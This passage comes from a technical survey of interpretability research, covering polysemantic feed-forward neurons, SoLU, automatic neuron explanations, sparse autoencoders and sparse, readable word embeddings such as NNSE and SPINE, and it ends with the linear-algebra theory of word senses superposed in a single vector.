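where x is the input vector, f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the sum runs over the layer's neurons. The vector kᵢ determines what excites neuron i, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the layer's output, in proportion to its activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these vectors keys and values, because the layer resembles a memory that looks up stored items by how well they match the input.

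Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model has 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer, and they drew ten at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to a graduate student in language processing, who listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of them and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a repeated topic.

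The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to prefixes that ended in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

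Geva and colleagues took this as evidence that people can interpret the neurons, but an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is also evidence against each neuron having only one meaning. That evidence is weaker when a neuron's patterns overlap. One neuron in layer 6 had two patterns, "military" and "ends with 'base' or 'bases'", and its top prefixes were about soldiers leaving their bases and bombers flying to Japanese bases. Both patterns describe much the same text, so the neuron is not clearly polysemantic. Some patterns may also have arisen by chance, since a pattern needed only three similar prefixes among 25 and only one student judged each neuron.

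The neurons' outputs were harder to interpret individually. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's value vector into a ranking of possible next words, then compared the top word with the word that actually followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

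### A different meaning in every corpus

The patterns in a neuron's top examples also depend on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

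Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" in a looser sense than it has in a feed-forward layer. They represented each sentence by the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence, and called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron.

To find out how general the effect was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora and made sets of ten. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

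Szegedy and colleagues had found the same similarity between neurons and random directions in image classifiers. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in some direction often come from a single cluster with a shared subject. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy from the vectors alone. The furthest cluster and the apparent meaning therefore change with the corpus. Some patterns probably came from the readers, since one person recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions and another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

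Some directions did have a consistent meaning across all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each corpus by a neuron's value, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the frequency rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four, far more than chance would produce. These trends run through the whole range of a neuron's values, so they are hard to find by reading only the ten sentences with the highest values.

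The result for random directions may not apply to feed-forward neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates that do not come directly from a function like ReLU, so there was less reason to expect them to do better than random directions. The warning about narrow corpora still applies, because Geva and colleagues searched only Wikipedia. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron there, and the same neurons could have other patterns in novels or code.

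### Changing the activation function

By 2022, researchers at Anthropic regarded feed-forward neurons as a major obstacle to understanding language models. Polysemantic neurons seemed to them more common in transformers than in vision models, and they later described one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to train models with clearer neurons. They replaced the usual activation function, GELU, with

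SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest values. Each value is then multiplied by its own share. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that has one neuron to itself therefore keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

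On its own, SoLU made the models perform as though they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, an operation that rescales the whole vector to a standard size. With the LayerNorm, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

Three of the researchers compared neurons from five ordinary models and five SoLU models, judging 60 from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at passages in which it was strongly active, usually about 20 of them, with the activations marked in red. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

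| Model | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the difference at 64 layers amounts to about five neurons and could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

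Three of the clearer neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Another responded only to numbers that gave a count of people. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the output can be read directly from the weights. One neuron in such a model was active on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and also raised the probability of random-looking strings of mixed capital and lowercase letters.

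However, the LayerNorm raised a doubt about the gain in interpretability. If SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, and no strong feature is present, the LayerNorm enlarges everything again. The feature then reaches the next layer at nearly full strength, although someone looking at the neurons before the LayerNorm would not notice it. One of the researchers examined this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this pattern. Among the weaker activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

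That check was informal and not blind, but its result is consistent with the models' performance, which fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered once those features could pass through. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to see and hidden others.

Top passages show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning in those passages would usually have one meaning overall, but they later added a warning that further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence about the strongest activations than about whole neurons.

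*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a stricter form of the same idea. Its models use TopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. For each of 100 neurons, a language model used a written description of the neuron to predict where it would be active. The average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary model as wide as the sparse one reached 0.667, so width explains little of the gain. If TopK sets the other activations to exactly zero, it also prevents the workaround that Elhage and colleagues suspected, because a zero stays zero when rescaled. Several features could still share the neurons that remain active.

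### Counting on a larger scale

The results of studying only 60 or 160 neurons can depend heavily on which neurons were chosen. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to search whole models for neurons that matched chosen concepts. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k neurons to detect a property of the text, such as its language. Setting k = 1 finds the single neuron that best detects the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, single neurons often seemed dedicated to one property of the context, whereas early layers represented many properties with combinations of neurons that each responded to several things.

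This gives broader support to Karpathy's and Radford's findings, but it has the same limitation as the sentiment test. In probing, researchers choose a property and then look for a neuron that distinguishes it. A high score shows that the neuron does so in the labelled text, but the neuron may also respond to things nobody labelled.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also from 2023, started with the neurons instead. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. The explanation's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL.

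Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI says most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers.

A neuron can score badly because it responds to several things, because it responds to one thing that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 missed the pattern, so the low scores do not show that 299 in 300 neurons are polysemantic. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models, so the method explains at least part of the shortfall. Scores also rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples.

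Explanations with high scores can also be unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations that OpenAI's method rated most highly. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text. The second checked whether changing the neuron's value made the model behave as if the concept had changed. The explanations had high error rates in the first test, and the neurons had little or no effect in the second. Many neurons that seemed to have one clear meaning therefore either responded to other things as well or made little difference to how the model used the concept.

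According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later work on automatic descriptions builds on OpenAI's procedure. Choi and colleagues trained a smaller model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to describe neurons and to predict activations from the descriptions. Other groups applied the procedure to the hidden units of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

### Recent arguments for neurons

Some evidence supported the shift from interpreting neurons to interpreting sparse autoencoder units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares random feed-forward neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with random units from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, typically because they responded in several unrelated contexts. The autoencoder units also did better in an automatic comparison of 100 of each, in which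 another Claude model wrote the explanations.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller difference in open models. One of them looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder units from a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, without being told which was which, and could make sense of 14 of the neurons and 15 of the autoencoder units. Most of both groups could not be interpreted, so the near tie is as much evidence against the autoencoder as for the neurons. The judging was also not fully blind in effect, because the same person could later recognise ordinary neurons 86% of the time from the pattern of their activation values.

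The autoencoder scored modestly higher than the neurons on the automatic test, 0.782 against 0.710. Neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.679, only slightly below the trained neurons. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations in the layer, the neurons' score rose to 0.772. But those ten neurons accounted for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, while the autoencoder accounted for 70%. Much of the difficulty in describing neurons seems to come from their weaker activations, which are still needed to account for most of the layer's output.

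A different defence is that a task may require relatively few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should rate "are" as more likely than "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference, kept the neurons that contributed most, and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the difference almost completely, while setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. The same number of autoencoder units did no better.

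Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the layer's output, after the value vectors have mixed the neurons together. A circuit measured at the output needed about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, where the nonlinear function gives the axes a special role. A better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

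They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

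This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units for tracing a computation, but it does not show that they are monosemantic. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is described as responding mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". Their roles are clear only when they are viewed with the rest of their group and on this particular question. A neuron can be one of 200 that matter for verbs and have a different role in the next sentence. Arora and colleagues also say that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways of grouping them are needed.

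*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) presents a method that splits feed-forward activations into features that each combine several neurons. These features did about as well as autoencoder units on interpretability tests and were better for steering the model's output. The same neurons often contributed to several features, and broad concepts shared neurons with more specific ones. Recent defenders of neurons can therefore accept that a single neuron may have several meanings. They disagree with users of sparse autoencoders about whether the model's own neurons, in the right groups, are enough, or whether researchers must learn a separate dictionary.

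## Turning dense word vectors into sparse, readable ones

The coordinate axes of word2vec and GloVe vectors are arbitrarily oriented, so users have no reason to defend them as some researchers defend neurons. Anyone who wants readable dimensions has to replace them. From 2012, several groups at Carnegie Mellon University tried to make word vectors whose individual dimensions a person could name, while still performing about as well as the originals in language tasks.

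*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) illustrates the problem with an embedding made by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a table of word counts. The nearest neighbours of "pear" in this embedding were "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon", so the vector as a whole placed "pear" among other fruit. But on the dimension where "pear" had its largest value, the top words were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search".

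Murphy and colleagues took their idea of a better vector from psychology studies in which people list the properties of everyday things. The combined answers for each thing usually contain about 10 to 20 properties, and different kinds of things share few of them. People also list the properties a thing has rather than those it lacks, so they don't mention that dogs have no wheels. The researchers therefore wanted vectors with many dimensions, no negative values, and only a few nonzero values for each word.

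### Sparse vectors from word counts

Murphy and colleagues' method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), starts from counts of words in web text. They used 16 billion words to count grammatical relations, such as how often the adjective "successful" describes "coach", and 10 million documents to count which words occur in which document. They replaced each count with the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurred than chance would predict, and set negative results to zero. To save computing time, they then used SVD to reduce each of the two resulting tables to 1,000 columns, which left 2,000 numbers for each of 35,560 words.

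NNSE then applies sparse coding with an L1 penalty to these lists of 2,000 numbers. It requires coefficients to be nonnegative and limits each atom to a length of at most one. Each word's sparse code becomes its new vector.

Murphy and colleagues made versions with 50, 300 and 1,000 dimensions. None is overcomplete, because the input has 2,000 dimensions. In the largest version, a word had 51 nonzero values on average, so about 95% of the values were zero. "Motorbike" had its largest value, 0.69, on a dimension whose top words included "bike", "harley" and "cycling". Its next largest values were on dimensions for leisure vehicles, car dealerships, lawyers and accidents, and motor racing. Most of these describe settings in which people write about motorbikes, rather than properties people would list if a psychologist asked them to describe a motorbike, such as having two wheels.

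With only 50 dimensions, the average dimension was nonzero for 6,422 words, compared with 1,818 in the largest version. Murphy and colleagues suggest that when there are few dimensions, each has to represent several concepts. Olah and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. They thought that sharing neurons between concepts let the classifiers use fewer of them.

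### Sparse vectors from finished embeddings

Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to embeddings that others had already trained, so they did not need the text those embeddings were trained on. They minimised the same squared error and L1 penalty, but added a term that penalises long atoms instead of capping their length. In the main version, the coefficients could be positive or negative. A second version required them to be zero or positive, then replaced every positive value with a one. Each dimension of these binary vectors works like a category that a word either belongs to or doesn't.

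Ordinary gradient descent on this objective leaves many coefficients small but not exactly zero. Faruqui and colleagues therefore used a variant that tracks each coefficient's average gradient, excluding the L1 penalty, and sets the coefficient to zero if that average is no larger in magnitude than λ, the penalty's weight.

They tried the method on four embeddings: GloVe, skip-gram, one that takes account of the whole document around a word, and one trained on text in several languages.

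| Starting embedding | Original dimensions | Sparse dimensions | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% |
| Whole-document | 50 | 500 | 98% |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% |

The vectors have a high share of zeros because Faruqui and colleagues considered only settings that gave at least 90% zeros. They chose among those settings by how well the vectors matched people's similarity ratings for 353 pairs of words.

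The L1 penalty treats all dimensions alike, although some properties are more general than others. *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues, 2015) arranges the dimensions in trees and learns the word vectors directly from word counts. Its penalty allows a dimension to be nonzero only if all the dimensions above it in its tree are also nonzero. The top dimensions then tend to capture contexts that matter for most words, and the lower ones more specific contexts. These vectors did better on word similarity and sentiment than several other kinds trained on the same news text. The benchmark tasks did not measure whether people could read the dimensions.

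### SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word vectors

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used a sparse autoencoder for the same job. Their network takes a finished 300-dimensional vector x from GloVe or word2vec and computes

z = f(xW + b) and x̃ = zV + c,

where z has 1,000 entries and x̃ is the network's reconstruction of x. The list z becomes the word's new vector, and the rows of V correspond to the atoms in sparse coding. Sparse coding has to solve a separate minimisation problem to find the code for each word, whereas a trained autoencoder computes the code in one step.

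The function f is a ReLU capped at one, so every entry of z lies between zero and one. Subramanian and colleagues rejected the sigmoid, whose outputs also lie between zero and one, because it never reaches exactly zero. They also added random noise to the input during training, which made the codes about 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

Training minimises the sum of three losses. The reconstruction loss is the average of ‖x − x̃‖² over all words. The average sparsity loss is

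Σ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)²,

where the sum runs over the hidden units and ρₕ is the average value of unit h across all words. A unit adds to this loss only if its average is above 0.15. The partial sparsity loss is the average over words of

Σ zₕ(1 − zₕ),

which is zero when every value is exactly zero or one and greatest when every value is 0.5.

The partial sparsity loss is needed because a low average activation does not guarantee any zeros. Suppose the permitted average is 0.5 and a unit has the value 0.5 on each of four words. The average sparsity loss is zero even though the unit is active on every word, but the partial sparsity loss adds 0.25 for each word. A unit with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 has the same average and adds nothing to either loss. At a similar reconstruction error, including the partial sparsity loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec.

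Subramanian and colleagues tried replacing the two sparsity losses with an L1 penalty. To make the dimensions as coherent as the original losses did, they had to make the penalty so strong that the reconstruction suffered. They also objected that L1 ignores which dimensions are zero for which words. Suppose there are two dimensions, and each word has a one on one of them and a zero on the other. The L1 penalty is the same whether all the words use the second dimension or half of them use each, though the first arrangement wastes a dimension. The average sparsity loss is lower when the words are split evenly, because it penalises a dimension that is active on too many words.

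The new dimensions sometimes separated different uses of a word. In the word2vec version, one of the most active dimensions for "remote" had top words such as "villages" and "huts", and another had "button", "click" and "keyboard". Other researchers made separating word senses their main aim, using dictionaries of what they called discourse atoms.

### The word intrusion test

A few well-chosen examples can make any method look good, so researchers needed a way to measure readability. They adopted the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for topic models, programs that group words by subject. Faruqui and colleagues give this example of a question:

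naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

To make such a question, the experimenter picks a dimension and ranks the whole vocabulary by its value on that dimension. The four highest words here are "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". The experimenter then adds an intruder, "identity", from the bottom half of the ranking. The intruder must also be in the top 10% on some other dimension, which rules out words with low values everywhere. "Identity" was one of the top words on another dimension, along with "relationships", "connections" and "relations". The experimenter shuffles the five words and asks a judge which one does not belong. Random guessing would give the right answer 20% of the time.

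A correct answer shows that the top words share something the intruder lacks, but the judge may not be able to name it. Only "naval" and "marine" concern the sea, and a judge might pick "identity" just because it is the only one of the five words that cannot be an adjective.

Faruqui and colleagues made 100 questions from the original vectors and 100 from the sparse ones, and gave each question to three judges. The judges' average accuracy was 57% for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, and agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%. However, the questions covered only the 25 dimensions in each embedding with the highest variance across words. For GloVe, that is less than 1% of the 3,000 sparse dimensions, and the others may be harder to read.

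Subramanian and colleagues chose 300 dimensions of each kind of vector at random, which gives a better idea of a typical dimension. They tested these on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer.

| Starting embedding | Original vectors | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
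| word2vec | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |

Workers did little better than guessing on the original dimensions. For GloVe, all three workers chose the same word in 47% of the questions about SPINE vectors, compared with 22% for the original vectors.

The gap between SPINE and Faruqui's method is large, but the comparison somewhat favours SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence known to correlate with human judgements. For Faruqui's method, they used the settings its inventors recommended, which had been chosen for performance on word similarity. They also reduced its output from 3,000 dimensions to 1,000 to match SPINE.

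Murphy and colleagues had used a harder version of the test, with five top words and one intruder, so guessing would be right only 17% of the time. In one question, "quickly" was the intruder among "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet". Majority votes identified the intruder in 72% of the questions for NNSE with 50 dimensions, 92% with 300 and 86% with 1,000. SVD vectors of the same sizes scored 44%, 46% and 28%. The lower NNSE score at 50 dimensions fits the suggestion that when there are few dimensions, each has to mix several concepts, but adding dimensions beyond 300 did not make them more readable.

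All of these tests use only the words with the highest values in each dimension. In the largest NNSE version, the average dimension is nonzero for more than 1,800 words, and a question uses five of them. The words with lower values might include unrelated ones that the test would miss, which is also a problem with judging a vision neuron by its top images.

### Do the sparse vectors still work?

An embedding would be easy to read if it gave every word its own dimension, with a one there and zeros elsewhere, but the vectors would no longer show that pears are like plums. Subramanian and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off in SPINE. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the dimensions became easier to read, but performance on language tasks fell severely. With 500, the dimensions were harder to read.

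SPINE vectors of the chosen size had mixed results on seven language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, and matching people's ratings of word similarity. Those made from GloVe did better than GloVe on six of the seven, but those made from word2vec did better than word2vec on only three. Both did worse than the original vectors on word similarity.

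Faruqui and colleagues found more consistent gains on a similar set of tasks. Averaged over all tasks and all four embeddings, their sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher than the originals (75.2 against 71.0), and their binary vectors scored 4.8 points higher than the originals. The multilingual embedding, which started with a lower average than GloVe or skip-gram, gained 6.7 points, while skip-gram gained only 1.4.

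Part of this improvement may come from the vectors being longer. Most of the tasks used a simple classifier that gives each dimension a weight, and such a classifier can draw more distinctions with 3,000 dimensions than with 300. The scores for GloVe did rise steadily as Faruqui and colleagues went from 300 dimensions to 3,000. They also tried two simpler ways to make vectors with many zeros at the original length, and both gave lower average scores than the original vectors. The results support sparse coding into a longer vector, but they do not show that zeros are useful in themselves.

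In the tests by Murphy and colleagues, NNSE only matched SVD and needed about 1,000 dimensions to do so, while SVD did best with 200 to 300. One test used brain scans of nine people who had thought about the properties of 60 everyday things, such as tools and vegetables. A simple model learned to predict a person's brain activity from a word's vector, then had to match two new words to their scans. The best results for NNSE and SVD were nearly identical. Murphy and colleagues concluded that NNSE contains much the same information as SVD but distributes it differently among the dimensions.

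### Atoms with names chosen in advance

With all these methods, a person still has to look at the top words of each dimension and think of a name. In *Word Equations* (2020), Templeton avoided this step by using the vectors of existing words as atoms, so every atom already had a name. Templeton presented the method at a workshop in 2021 and later worked on sparse autoencoders at Anthropic.

Templeton started with FastText, another 300-dimensional embedding. From its 30,000 most frequent words, Templeton kept about 11,000 uncapitalised nouns, verbs and adjectives, then selected nearly 3,000 of them as atoms, favouring words that were similar to many others but not to atoms already chosen. The dictionary was then fixed, so the program only had to find the codes, which it did by using FISTA to minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. The coefficients could be negative.

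In early trials, the codes mixed grammar with meaning, so Templeton added 11 grammatical atoms. One was the average vector of all nouns, and another was the average difference between singular and plural nouns. Templeton made these atoms perpendicular to one another and removed their directions from the word atoms. A word's grammatical coefficients are then dot products, and sparse coding is needed only for what remains.

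The result for each word reads like an equation. Leaving out the grammatical terms, the largest terms for "carbon" are

carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms.

The four smaller terms are "aluminum", "greenhouse", "forestry" and "sink". As with "motorbike" in NNSE, many of the terms describe where the word occurs rather than what it means. "Global" appears because of global warming, and "sink" because of the phrase "carbon sink".

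The names also make it easier to see how a simple classifier works. Templeton trained one to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its largest weights were negative for "dreadful", "horrible" and "dull", and positive for "fabulous". It classified 87.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.4% for one trained on the original FastText vectors. The positive weight on "shall" was puzzling, but the top words on that dimension were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it seemed to stand for a formal tone, which is less likely in an angry review.

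In the word intrusion test, people found the intruder 80% of the time for Templeton's vectors, 77% for vectors made with Faruqui's method and 31% for FastText. The first two figures are within each other's margin of error. When people also saw the atom's name as a hint, their accuracy on Templeton's vectors rose to 84%, significantly better than for Faruqui's method. This shows that the names are informative, but the comparison is uneven because Faruqui's dimensions had no names to show.

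Faruqui's method scored 77% in Templeton's test but 28% and 42% in Subramanian's, although both studies chose dimensions at random. Templeton started from a different embedding, kept all 3,000 dimensions and showed people only common lowercase words. The intruder could be any of these words ranked in the bottom half for that dimension. Scores on this test can therefore be used to rank methods within one experiment, but they aren't comparable between papers.

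The atoms' names can also be misleading. In *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (2020), a longer account of the same work, Templeton examined individual atoms by hand. The atom "mater" helped to represent the names of many colleges, presumably through the phrase "alma mater". "Cruft" was used for technical terms, fantasy terms and acronyms. The top words for "apparatus" included "machinery" and "equipment", but also "judiciary", which fits the sense in "the apparatus of the state". Since each atom is an ordinary word vector, it includes all the senses of that word. A learned atom does not have to match any one word, so it could in principle represent a single sense.

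The sparse codes also did badly on analogies like the one about "king" and "queen". Accuracy was 88% with FastText vectors, 65% with Faruqui's, which had 136 nonzero values per word on average, and 50% with Templeton's, which had 127. A stronger penalty, which left about 20 nonzero values, reduced the accuracy of Templeton's vectors to 20%. The weaker penalty preserved most of the information, since ordinary vectors rebuilt from those codes scored 83%. But similar words can receive quite different codes. "Swim" and "swimming" should differ only in grammar, but "swim" uses the atoms "walk" and "surf", while "swimming" uses "walking", "surfing" and "volleyball". Solving an analogy involves adding, subtracting and comparing whole vectors, so these differences cause errors.

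With the atoms fixed in advance, the reconstruction error was only slightly larger than with a learned dictionary at the same level of sparsity. Templeton also replaced the carefully selected words with random ones from the same list of 11,000. At the stronger penalty, the reconstruction was equally good, accuracy on film reviews was about one point higher, and accuracy on analogies fell only from 20% to 18%. Many different sets of words therefore make almost equally good dictionaries for the same embedding, so a small reconstruction error is weak evidence that the embedding is composed of the atoms in any one set.

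## Word senses as parts of one vector

Each of Templeton's atoms carried all the senses of a word. Four years before Templeton's work, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that when an embedding gives a word only one vector, the word's senses are still present in it, added together, and that sparse coding can approximately recover them. A common view at the time was that training blends the senses irretrievably.

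For "tie", the claim is that

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃) + …,

where tie₁ is the garment, tie₂ the drawn match and tie₃ the act of fastening. The vectors on the right are hypothetical. They are the vectors that training would have produced if someone had gone through the whole corpus, marked each "tie" with its sense, and treated the senses as separate words. Arora and colleagues say that the senses lie in "linear superposition", by which they mean only that the vector is a weighted sum. Interpretability researchers later used "superposition" in a narrower way.

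The claim isn't obviously true. Merging two words adds their counts, but word2vec and GloVe turn counts into vectors using exponentials and logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

The claim also depends on what counts as a sense. Arora and colleagues equate a sense with a distribution of neighbouring words. "Paint" therefore has two senses in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural" if different words tend to surround the two uses, regardless of how a dictionary defines the word. The garment and fastening senses of "tie" are related in meaning, but they count as separate because they appear near different words.

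### A word's vector and its average context

The mathematical argument starts from a model of how text comes about, which the same group had introduced to explain why methods like word2vec work. At each point in a text there is a topic, represented by a vector c, and the probability that the next word is w is

p(w | c) = exp(c · v(w)) / Z(c),

where Z(c) is the sum of the numerator over all words. Arora and colleagues call c a discourse vector. In the original model, c wanders slowly over the surface of a sphere, so neighbouring words share nearly the same topic. When they fitted this model to Wikipedia, each topic put most of its probability on about 100 words. Two topics looked alike to people when their dot product was at least 0.85, and quite different when it was 0.5 or less.

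For the version published in 2018, Arora and colleagues simplified the model. Each short window of n words now gets its own topic, which comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the n words are independent draws given that topic. From this they derived Theorem 1, which relates a word's vector to the text around it:

v(w) ≈ A m(w).

Here m(w) is the average context of w, computed by averaging the word vectors within each window that contains w, then averaging over all such windows. The matrix A is the same for every word.

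The proof computes the average topic of the windows containing w in two ways. If we know only that w occurs, the topic c follows the Gaussian distribution multiplied by exp(c · v(w)) and divided by Z(c). This product is also a Gaussian, centred at a fixed matrix times v(w). If we know all n words in the window, the centre is, by the same reasoning, another fixed matrix times the sum of the n word vectors. The average of this second centre over all windows that contain w must equal the first centre. So one matrix times v(w) equals another matrix times m(w), up to a factor of n, and solving for v(w) gives A.

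The product is Gaussian only if Z(c) grows with the length of c in a suitably regular way, which Arora and colleagues assume. The model also ignores word order and grammar, and assumes that each window has only one topic. Real sentences break all these conditions, so experiments are needed to test whether the theorem describes real embeddings.

Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) ran one such experiment in *A La Carte Embedding*, which shares some authors with the word-sense work. They computed the average context of each word in a large corpus, then used linear regression to find the matrix A that best maps these averages to the words' existing vectors. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and existing vectors reached 0.9 or more.

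That figure comes from the same words they used to fit A, and a 300 × 300 matrix has 90,000 adjustable entries. A better test is whether A works on words left out of the fit. Khodak and colleagues took 300 such words, applied A to the sum of the vectors in each word's dictionary definition, and looked up where the word's original vector ranked among the nearest neighbours of the result. The median rank was 165.5 out of more than 250,000. Without A, the sum alone gave a median rank of 3,381, or 861 after removing common words such as "the". A single linear map therefore captures much of the relation between contexts and vectors, even for words it was not fitted to.

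### From contexts to weights

Theorem 2 follows from Theorem 1 in a few lines. Suppose two unrelated words, w₁ and w₂, occur f₁ and f₂ times, and we replace every occurrence of either with one new word. Of the windows that contain the new word, a share f₁/(f₁ + f₂) used to contain w₁ and the rest used to contain w₂. The average context of the new word is therefore the average of the two old ones, weighted by these shares. Multiplying by A preserves weighted averages, so

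v(new) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) v(w₁) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) v(w₂).

The same holds for the senses of a real word if we treat them as separate words with the same spelling. If 60% of the uses of "tie" refer to drawn matches, 30% to garments and 10% to fastening, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The derivation assumes that the merger leaves A and the vectors of all other words unchanged. This is reasonable when only one pair of words merges, since nearly all the text stays the same. The derivation also assumes that there is enough text for the averages to converge and that few windows contain both w₁ and w₂.

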